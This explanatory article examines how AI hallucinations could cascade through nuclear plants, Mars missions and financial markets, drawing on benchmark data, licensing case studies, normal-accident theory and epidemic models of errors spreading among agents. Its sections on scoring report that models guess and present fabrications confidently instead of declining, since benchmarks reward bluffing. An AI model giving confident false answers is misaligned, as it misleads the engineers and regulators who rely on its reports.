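# How a fabricated AI output could cascade through nuclear, spaceflight and financial systems

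## What a hallucination is and how one error becomes a cascade

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. Current models also search the web, write and run programs, and carry out tasks that would take a person a day. A model that acts through software in this way is an AI agent. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that never happened or a pressure rating that appears in no manual. Most hallucinations do no harm beyond wasting some time. But in nuclear plants, space missions and financial markets, a hallucination might start a cascade, a failure in which one fault causes others, so that the damage exceeds what the first fault could do alone.

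Nobody has traced a disaster in any of these three sectors to a hallucination. The concern is therefore partly inferred from how often models fabricate information and how older machines in the same industries have responded to false values.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers define hallucination slightly differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a hallucination if neither the model's training nor the documents in its context support it. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses small artificial worlds, such as grids, chess boards and computer terminals, and counts any output that contradicts the state of the world.

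An output can be supported by a source and still be false, as when a model accurately copies a wrong figure from a manual. A model can also guess a rating and happen to be right, which makes the output true but unsupported. Anyone running a plant should count the lucky guess as a failure too, since guessing will probably produce a wrong number later.

People often confuse hallucination with three other sources of false information. One is a faulty sensor. A pressure gauge with a physical fault may drift, freeze at one value or jump to the end of its scale. Engineers know these signs, and they install several gauges to compare their readings. A model that correctly reports the reading on a stuck gauge has not hallucinated. A pressure that a model invents shows none of these signs and will usually fall within the normal range.

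A programmer can fix a coding mistake for good by correcting the line that causes it, but a hallucination has no such line and can change from one run to the next. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. When a model writes software, a hallucination can become an ordinary bug, such as a call to a function that does not exist.

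The last is the deliberate fake, whose author chooses its target and timing. Hallucinations are untargeted, so most occur where they can do little damage. Once inside a system, though, a deliberate fake and a hallucination look much the same, so the history of false news and false alarms is useful evidence even where no AI was involved.

### Why models fabricate

Kalai and colleagues give one cause for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the statistical pattern of its training text. Their argument compares writing a statement with an easier task, which is looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. Take a test set of half true statements and half random plausible errors, and let the model "judge" a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. Then, for any pretrained model:

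error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones. The ratio is small for something like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

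This matters most for arbitrary facts that no pattern predicts, such as a person's birthday or the rating of one valve in one plant. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second cause is how developers score models afterwards. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points at *t* = 0.9. With that penalty, a model with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 points by guessing, compared with 0.4 under the usual scoring,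 so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

Benchmark designers have moved somewhat in this direction. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, now gives hallucination rate 5% of the weight in the firm's main index, though accuracy on the same questions still gets 10%.

Kalai and colleagues also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks answers up in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it would make a poor assistant. It is harder to get a general model to decline questions it can't answer reliably, and Fan and colleagues found that models are worst at this when the facts are real but obscure. Models tended to decline questions about fictitious artworks and research papers, but guessed more often about real ones that few people had written about. Most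 of the equipment data in a power station is also real but obscure.

### How often it happens

Hallucination rates depend on the task and on what the tester counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* contains 3,000 hard factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions. Fan and colleagues ran three-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and programming, required citations, and checked claims against the full text of the source. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts invented names among the software packages that models mention.

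*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception rather than fabrications in the strict sense. But a perceptual error, such as a misread dial, enters a report in the same way as a fabrication.

| Test | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
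|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, hard facts | Gemini 4 Carbon | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 4% |
| Artificial Analysis, hard facts | Claude Fable 5.2 | The same | about 57% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Five models, early 2026 | Invented names, as a share of package mentions | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | Unsupported claims (for code, answers with an invented element) | 30.2% |
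| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, without search | The same | 60.0% |
| Kelly and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | Failures on a single try at an easy task | 2.2% |
| Kelly and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | Sets of four similar tasks with any failure in 16 tries | 7.6% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best result of any model, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67. That implies it gave false answers to about 12% of all the questions, or roughly one hard question in eight. Those false answers make up 57% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. For a control room with an engineer on hand to look things up, that is probably more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

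Some models released in 2026 were more accurate than earlier ones but also more prone to bluffing. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, the firm measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, then the most accurate model on the test. Net scores have still risen steeply overall. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. The best score is now 67, on a version of the test without the questions that had become too easy.

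Fan and colleagues tested models from late 2025. Newer models presumably do better, but the study's breakdown of errors remains useful. Crude errors, which are easy to catch, are disappearing first. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the share whose cited source did not support the claim fell only to 29.5%. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in a Russian-language article for *TechInsider*, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never cited works that do not exist.

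Low failure rates also add up over many tasks. If errors occurred at random, a 2.2% failure rate would produce at least one error in a batch of a hundred tasks about nine times in ten. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rate should be lower for ordinary office work, but a large organisation runs far more than a hundred tasks.

### Five steps from a wrong number to a cascade

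Five things have to happen for a false output to do serious harm. A model produces it, someone accepts it, someone restates it in another form, someone acts on it, and other systems react to that action in ways that make the damage worse.

The maintenance office of a nuclear plant asks a model to summarise forty pages of records on a valve in a cooling-water line. The valve is rated for 16 bar, but the records mention its nameplate without giving the rating. The model writes that the rating is 25 bar, which is a standard one for valves of this kind, so the error doesn't look odd.

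An engineer reads the summary, finds it sensible and signs it. Checking it properly would mean going to the valve or to the manufacturer's file. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduates took around ten hours to verify about 120 claims from ten model answers. Few maintenance offices have that much time. The errors can also be small. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Replacing the engineer with a second model may not help much either, since in *HalluWorld* models consistently relied on statements from their environment over what they had observed directly.

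Next, a planner types "25 bar" into the plant's equipment database. This may be the most important of the five steps, because the figure is no longer linked to the summary and has the same standing as every number that came from a manufacturer. A model that later consults the database and repeats "25 bar" is not hallucinating by Fan and colleagues' definition, because it has a source. They also found that errors can persist within a single conversation, where 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer appeared again in later ones.

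Months later another engineer uses the database to write a test procedure and sets the test pressure at 20 bar, and the valve cracks during the test. Until then, anyone could have corrected the error with a few keystrokes.

Pressure in the line drops. The control system starts a standby pump, as designed, and the pump pushes more water out through the crack. Equipment that depended on the line overheats and switches itself off, the reactor shuts down, and the electricity grid loses a large power station without warning. *AI Safety Under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey of failures in AI-supported systems, warns that AI agents can similarly turn small errors into significant damage because their workflows automatically pass along erroneous outputs and actions.

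### Coupling, common causes and safe states

Most false statements are stopped somewhere along this path. A stage's escape probability is the chance that a false statement passes through it undetected. Three checks in a row that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a thousand, provided they fail independently.

Supposedly independent parts often fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the plant in the example has two cooling lines so that cooling continues if one fails. If both use the same type of valve, and both test procedures take their pressure from the same database entry, the second line offers no protection against an error in that entry. Using one AI model to check another has a similar weakness. Kelly and colleagues describe a spatial puzzle with four versions. Of 18 models from three competing companies, 15 failed the same version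 and mostly solved the others. If three checkers each miss one error in ten and have the same blind spot, together they miss closer to one in ten than the one in a thousand expected if they failed independently.

Coupling is how directly and quickly one part of a system reacts to another. The tighter the coupling, the less time there is to intervene. A database that a technician reads before each job is loosely coupled to the plant. It would be tightly coupled if software took the rating from the database and adjusted the pressure automatically. How much this matters also depends on whether the system has a safe state, a harmless condition that operators or automatic controls can put it into. The three sectors differ a good deal in this respect.

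A reactor that has been shut down stays safe only if it is cooled continuously. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat, roughly 6.5% of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1.5% an hour later and 0.4% after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 195 megawatts at first and still 12 the next day. Pumps, pipes and valves have to carry this heat away, and the valve in the example could be one of them. But the paperwork before an action in a nuclear plant is slow, which leaves weeks or months to find a wrong number.

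A spacecraft cruising between planets can go into safe mode. It switches off nonessential systems, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions, for days if necessary. It cannot do this during a landing. A Mars lander takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, and a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth. Controllers find out what happened after the landing is over, so any check for a false value has to take place before the descent or on board.

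Markets are the most tightly coupled of the three, largely by design, since prices exist so that traders can react to them. Trading programs react in thousandths of a second or less. Exchanges can halt trading, and in the United States a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops it for 15 minutes. A halt gives people time to find out whether a piece of news was true, but it does not reverse the losses of those who sold on the way down, because exchanges cancel only a narrow class of obviously mistaken trades.

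## Where AI outputs enter nuclear plants, space missions and markets today

As of late 2026, most AI outputs in nuclear plants and space missions still pass through a person before they lead to any physical action. In finance, some programs already act on an AI's output without a person in between. The table gives rough counts of the steps between output and action, since plants and firms differ. A step is any person, document or program that the output passes through before the action.

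| Use | Path from the AI's output to the action | People on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Search assistant in a nuclear plant | Engineer, work order, technician (3 steps) | At least two |
| Drafting a reactor licence application | Expert reviewer, applicant, regulator, plant staff (4) | Dozens |
| Regulator's review assistant | Technical reviewer, safety evaluation, licence change, plant staff (4) | Several at the regulator, more at the plant |
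| Planning a Mars rover's route | Simulation, engineers, radio link, rover (4) | The planning team |
| Sorting images aboard a satellite | Onboard software (1) | None |
| Research summary for a fund manager | Fund manager, trading desk (2) | One or two |
| Trading on machine-read news | Trading program, broker's automatic checks (2) | None |
| AI agent with a brokerage account | Broker's automatic checks (1) | None, unless the owner approves each order |

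### Assistants in nuclear plants

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI tools in 2026, and most did, according to an October article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes. The tools mostly deal with paperwork. A plant has to document its response to every problem, from a cracked sidewalk to a reactor fault, so after forty years it has a lot of documents to search.

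The California startup Atomic Canyon launched one such tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), in August. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two parts, one that answers questions using regulatory guides and industry standards, and another that finds relevant incidents at other plants and lets the user ask about them in a chat. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried NIVA during a six-month pilot.

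NIVA runs on Neutron, a platform that Atomic Canyon also connects to individual plants' records, including procedures, maintenance history and engineering files. Diablo Canyon in California was the first plant to get Neutron. The Markup (2025) reported that the plant received eight high-end Nvidia processors for it at the end of 2024.

These assistants are safer when they search for records than when they write answers from them. An engineer who gets the original record can read the valve's rating there. A written answer can cite a real record that doesn't support what it says, a problem Fan and colleagues found often in web search.

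Nuclearn, which the IEEE Spectrum article describes as Atomic Canyon's main competitor, counts more than 65 US partners. Its cofounder Jerrold Vincent says "ChatGPT for nuclear" is a fair first description of the product. According to the article, both companies' language models send their output to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Even outside the control room, AI used in maintenance can affect equipment that helps cool the reactor. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that Nuclearn's model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. These pumps supply the steam generators when the main supply fails, which helps cool the reactor after shutdown. If the model did find the fault, that is a real benefit. But a wrong diagnosis could have reached the pump in the same way,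 through an engineer who accepted it, a planner who wrote the work order and a technician who opened the pump.

NIVA's developers are also working on a troubleshooting assistant, which they planned to pilot before the end of 2026. If many plants use it, they could all get the same wrong diagnosis for the same type of pump. This would be a common-cause failure across companies that otherwise have little to do with each other.

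AI errors could also reach the control room more slowly, through operator training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are putting AI into the simulators that train reactor operators. If the AI taught an operator something false about how the plant behaves, the operator would carry that error into the control room, and software restrictions would not prevent it.

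Plants want these tools partly because they are short of staff. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* that the industry could not possibly reach its goals without generative AI to stretch its workforce. But the checks in the table also depend on that workforce. An engineer with thirty years at a plant may remember that the valve is rated for 16 bar, but a new engineer will probably look up the rating in the assistant.

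### AI in nuclear licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build, run or change a reactor. Its staff have their own AI tool, SimplifAI, which the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists as deployed. The agency also says there that AI does not replace professional judgment.

Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how agency staff use SimplifAI when a plant asks to run at higher power. Such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. Staff first check that the application is complete. Specialists then study it in detail, send the company questions, and write a safety evaluation with gaps to be filled from the company's answers. SimplifAI helps project managers with summaries and completeness checks. The agency is also testing whether SimplifAI can help specialists by comparing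 an application with earlier ones and pulling out the relevant parts of a plant's existing licence.

The sample prompt that deserves the most attention asks the model to sort each technical section of an application into one of three bins under the NRC's "graded approach", in which staff match the effort of a review to the importance of the subject. If the model makes a mistake in a summary, a specialist still has the section itself to read, but a mistake in the sorting could lead the specialist to read it less carefully. The prompt requires the model to explain each choice and name the criterion it used, so a project manager can check the sorting, and this check matters more than a routine administrative task.

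Companies and government laboratories are also testing AI for writing the licence applications that regulators review. In a demonstration for the Department of Energy, a tool from the startup Everstar wrote a 208-page application chapter in about a day. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a team would normally need four to six weeks. The chapter covered a generic gas-cooled reactor, and nobody submitted it as part of a real application. An expert who read it judged it about what one would expect of a first draft.

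The tool sometimes confused a safety limit, which a plant must never exceed, with an operating range, within which it normally runs. Both come from real documents, use the same units and often appear in the same table, so a reviewer who only checks that the number appears in the cited source will miss the error.

In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that generative AI doesn't belong in this process at all. They make three main arguments:

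- Engineers come to understand a plant's risks by working through the safety analysis, and the document only records what they have understood. A company that leaves the drafting to a model may end up with a good document and engineers who don't know why the plant is safe.
- A model can write convincing text with small errors and omissions, and even experts will struggle to find them. This is partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and to check less because it is there.
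- Checking the text carefully enough to overcome this would probably take longer than writing it without AI.

The first argument is the strongest, because it would hold even for a model that never made a mistake. The evidence behind the other two has aged. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but that was a 2024 model working from memory, while Everstar's tool searches the documents it is given. They compare such scores with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but a model's accuracy on quiz questions is a different quantity from the share of the time a safety system works. They also cite a news story saying OpenAI "admits" hallucinations are inevitable, although the paper behind the story, by Kalai and colleagues, rejects that view. Their evidence on lost time comes from a study of programmers using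 AI tools from early 2025.

A Department of Energy spokesperson told Nuclear News that experts wrote detailed instructions for each drafting stage, requiring the tool to cite its sources and check its own work. The department wants AI to write first drafts and experts to spend their time refining and reviewing them. Nakanishi lists similar safeguards: carefully selected documents, tested prompts and a human in the loop.

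Both sides therefore agree that models will make errors but disagree about whether expert reviewers will catch them. The department's comparison of one day with four to six weeks omits the most important figure, the time needed to check the draft.

The reviewers are also under pressure to be quick. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares the seven years and $500 million spent on NuScale's recent small reactor design with the 1.5 years that a presidential order now allows. The NRC aims to finish reviewing power increases in under 12 months. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (2026) in March that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back". By June, Sall was crediting AI with shortening reviews, by months according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). Saving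 time on searching and formatting would not reduce safety, but spending less time reading could.

### How a false sentence can lie dormant

Most errors in a working plant show up because something behaves oddly. But a safety analysis mostly covers events that have not happened, such as a broken pipe or a total loss of power, and a false statement about such an event may have no effect until the event occurs.

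Suppose the source documents for a new reactor say that a steel vessel normally runs at up to 350 °C and must never exceed 425 °C. The AI's draft analysis gives 425 °C as the top of the normal range. The expert reviewer finds 425 in the cited document and accepts the figure, and so does the regulator. Engineers then use the approved analysis to write the operating procedures and set the temperature alarm at 425 °C.

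The plant opens and the vessel runs at 340 °C for years. The alarm passes every routine test, because the tests check that it sounds at 425 °C. Then a cooling fan fails and the temperature starts to climb. The alarm doesn't sound until the vessel has reached its limit of 425 °C. An alarm set just above 350 °C would have given the operators about 75 degrees of warning.

If the fan fails about once in a hundred years of operation, the error has a 90% chance of going unnoticed for the first ten years and a 67% chance of going unnoticed for forty, the length of an initial US operating licence. If twenty reactors share the same analysis, though, one of them should have a fan failure about every five years.

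Meanwhile the sentence can spread, because an approved analysis becomes part of the plant's licensing basis, the documents that define what the regulator has agreed to. Neutron searches a plant's licensing basis to answer engineers' questions, and the NRC is testing SimplifAI for comparing new applications with precedents. Like the valve rating in the equipment database, the 425 °C figure would then have a trusted source, and a later applicant with a similar vessel might copy it.

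Engineers have always made mistakes like this without AI, and the nuclear industry has several layers of independent calculation to find them. This error would be unlikely to get past them all. AI makes that more likely mainly if it produces many more pages for the same number of reviewers, or if the same model drafts the application and helps check it.

### Plans for AI in reactor control

Lauderdale does not expect AI to make operating decisions in nuclear plants, and said people will be involved in running them for a "very, very long time" (translated from the Chinese technology site IT之家: *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI*, 2026). But in December 2025 a Department of Energy scientist presented a vision of AI-run nuclear power to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported it as a proposal to replace the humans in power plants. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis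 Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes work by Microsoft and the department on automating reactor control at national laboratories.

China has the most detailed published plan. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a roadmap for AI in its Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). ADANES is the reactor system, though *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes it as the AI. A particle accelerator fires a beam at a target, which releases neutrons into a reactor core that can't sustain a chain reaction without them. Switching off the beam stops the reaction, but the core still needs cooling.

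The roadmap has five layers: shared data, models of the reactor's physics, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents, and continuous learning. It covers the plant's life from design to maintenance. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, the planned uses include fast simulation, control of the accelerator beam, early warning of faults, and safety assessment.

Of all these plans, beam control would give an AI output the shortest path to a reactor, with no person in between. The accelerator, target and reactor would also be strongly coupled, which China News Service (2026) lists among the design's new challenges. The developers still have to verify the principle and the engineering before they build a demonstration plant. They say their approach, which combines data with physical models and expert experience, solves the problem of opaque AI, but they have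 yet to show this on a working reactor.

### Mars rovers and satellites

On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes that an AI had planned. These were the first AI-planned drives on another planet, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover. Human planners normally study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Because of the signal delay, nobody can steer the rover or stop it in time if the plan is wrong.

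The planner was Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. JPL's engineers gave it data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude examined orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised the path, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

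The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted position and hazards along the way. They also reviewed the route themselves before sending it. On Mars, the rover's own navigation software steers around obstacles between waypoints, although it can detect them only a short distance ahead.

By Anthropic's account, the engineers made only minor changes. One came from checking the route against photographs from the rover's own cameras, which showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used. The engineers divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard, and the Spirit rover got permanently stuck in it in 2009 on a route that humans had planned.

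A simulation can't detect ripples that are missing from its map, however many variables it checks. The engineers improved the route because they had a second, independent source of information about the ground. This check may become harder to maintain because NASA JPL hopes for drives of a kilometre or more with less work for the operators, and the far end of a long drive is often out of sight of the rover's cameras. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect AI to halve planning time, and some of the time saved could usefully be spent looking for ripples.

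Other AI in space already acts without human approval. NASA's AEGIS software has chosen rocks for the Curiosity rover's laser to study since 2016. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, used an AI chip to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to Earth. Both are narrow image-recognition programs that don't write text, so their errors are misclassifications, not hallucinations in the usual sense. An error would only waste a laser shot or lose a photograph. Space agencies have so far given AI the most freedom where a mistake can't damage the spacecraft, which seems sensible.

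### Banks, funds and trading programs

Finance has better statistics than the other two sectors. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters were using AI, and another tenth planned to start within three years. Of the uses firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making. In 24%, the system made decisions itself but referred critical or ambiguous cases to a person, and only 2% ran with no person involved.

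The 2% offers limited reassurance because it counts uses rather than decisions. A program that screens card payments for fraud may make millions of decisions a day, but it counts the same as an assistant that helps a lawyer with contracts and may make none. The survey is also two years old. Language models and similar general-purpose systems made up 17% of the uses then, and that share has very likely grown. In the same year, Australia's securities regulator examined 624 uses at 23 firms and also found that AI mostly supported human decisions.

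In the UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, which also suggests a risk of common-cause errors. If several banks ask the same model about a company and get the same false answer, they may sell the same shares on the same morning, each believing it has done its own research.

A false statement can reach the market slowly or quickly. In the slow case, a model summarises a company's accounts for an analyst, the analyst advises a fund manager, and the fund manager decides whether to trade. This takes hours or days, and at least one person has a reason to doubt a surprising number.

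On the fast path, no person reads the news before a trade. News agencies sell feeds formatted for computers. One program identifies the company and the event in each story and scores the story as good or bad for the share price. A second program buys or sells according to the score. The programs can trade on false information either because the story itself is false or because the first program misreads a true one, for instance by taking last year's loss for this year's.

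AI agents shorten the path further, because the same model reads the information and places the order. The US broker Alpaca offers software that lets a language model trade through a customer's account. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help, and four lost money. According to Nof1, several models in early test runs read price lists as running from oldest to newest when they ran from newest to oldest, even when the instructions stated the order. This error makes a falling price look like a rising one, so a model could buy when it would otherwise have sold.

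Nof1 fixed this by reversing the lists. A broker's automatic checks would probably not have caught the problem, because they test an order's size and price without access to the reasoning behind it.

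## Models of when a false statement spreads and when it dies out

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow began to ask why small faults become disasters in some systems. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he attributes this to two features. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't follow at the time. The other is tight coupling, which leaves no time to work out what is happening.

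Some part of any large system is always failing. Perrow argued that in a complex and tightly coupled system, two or more small failures will eventually combine and cascade, however hard people try to be safe. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design.

In the example of the valve with the false 25 bar rating, the complexity comes from two cooling lines depending on one database entry, and the coupling comes from the standby pump starting automatically.

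Extra safety equipment doesn't always help, because it adds parts that can interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow preferred to divide systems into modules so that a failure in one cannot spread to another. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he cites the US rules that separated commercial and investment banking from the 1930s until 1999. He thought society should abandon systems that could cause a catastrophe and could not be divided, such as existing nuclear plants.

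### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They concluded that an organisation can avoid system accidents if its people have the right habits. A later list gives five such habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to day-to-day operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to the people with the most experience. An engineer with the first two might well question a pressure rating that looks ordinary.

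Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes harm. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. These cases therefore support Perrow's view that tight coupling is dangerous, but provide little evidence on whether good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

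But Perrow's classification of industries also fits the accident record poorly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing much less prone to accidents, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

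Perrow's views on individual disasters also changed. He first described Fukushima as the kind of cascading disaster that normal accidents produce (Perrow, 2011). A year later he no longer considered it a normal accident, because the plant's owner had by then admitted ignoring tsunami warnings. Investigators usually find some mismanagement after a disaster, so few accidents would meet his definition of a normal accident.

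The engineering advice still holds. Designers can choose how tightly to couple a system, though looser coupling usually makes it less efficient, and Leveson and colleagues note that spacecraft designers choose loose coupling wherever they can. Dulac and colleagues add that an accident can happen without any part failing, because parts that work as intended can still interact unsafely. This applies to false statements too. When a database returns a false value of "25 bar" and a technician follows the written procedure, both are working as intended.

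### A threshold for networks of agents

Neither theory can tell an engineer whether a particular false statement will spread. For that, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted the mathematics of epidemics to groups of AI agents that read each other's messages. The model uses these quantities:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the false statement in round *t*.
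- β is the probability that a message from an agent holding the statement makes one reader adopt it in the next round.
- δ is the rate of correction, or the probability that an agent holding the statement drops it in a given round.
- *A* is a table of who reads whom. Its entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise.

Each round updates every agent's probability:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

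The first term covers an agent that already holds the statement and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that adopts it now. The product ∏ⱼ is the probability that no message the agent reads persuades it, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does.

When a false statement first appears, every *s*ᵢ is small. Almost all agents are still free to adopt it, so 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1. Two messages will rarely persuade the same agent at once, so the square bracket is close to β times the sum of *s*ⱼ over the agents that *i* reads. This gives

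**s**(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

where **s** is the list of all the probabilities and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

Every round therefore multiplies the list by the same matrix. After a few rounds, the list usually grows or shrinks by a steady factor, which depends on the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*). This is the size of the largest eigenvalue of *A*, an eigenvalue being a factor by which a matrix stretches some list without changing its proportions. If every agent reads *k* others, ρ(*A*) = *k*. The steady factor is 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), and it exceeds 1 when

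βρ(*A*) > δ

A false statement spreads if agents adopt it faster than they correct it. Epidemiologists have long used the same condition, which *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives as β/δ > 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is again the largest eigenvalue. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) showed that, for networks in which every link runs both ways, a wide range of disease models depend on the network's shape only through λ₁.

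Suppose three agents all read one another, and one of them adopts a false statement. Each agent reads two others, so ρ(*A*) = 2. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for a group in which everyone reads everyone. With these values, βρ(*A*) = 0.74, about thirty times δ, and the growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.74 = 1.715. The expected number of agents holding the statement therefore rises from 1 to about 1.7 after one round. The full equation, which accounts for the shrinking number of agents left to persuade, gives 2.2 after two rounds and 2.6 after three. In the long run, each agent has about a 96% chance of holding the statement.

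The rates would have to change a lot for the false statement to die out. If β stayed at 0.37, agents would have to drop the statement about three times in four every round. If δ stayed at 0.025, a reader would have to accept fewer than one false message in eighty.

The example is only an illustration, because the fitted values come from five agents passing around a random codeword. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it, and the experiment measured copying more than belief. Xie and colleagues estimated δ at 0.002 and 0.10 in two other fits, both for the agent framework AutoGen. The two values differ fifty-fold, although both fits are well above the threshold.

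Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, modelled computers that each get one chance to infect their neighbours before someone cleans them. In this version δ is 1, so the threshold is βρ(*A*) = 1. In a ring, each computer has two neighbours, so β = 0.9 gives βρ(*A*) = 1.8, which is above the threshold. But the infection stops in each direction the first time a computer fails to infect the next one. On average it reaches about 19 computers, whether the ring contains a thousand or a million.

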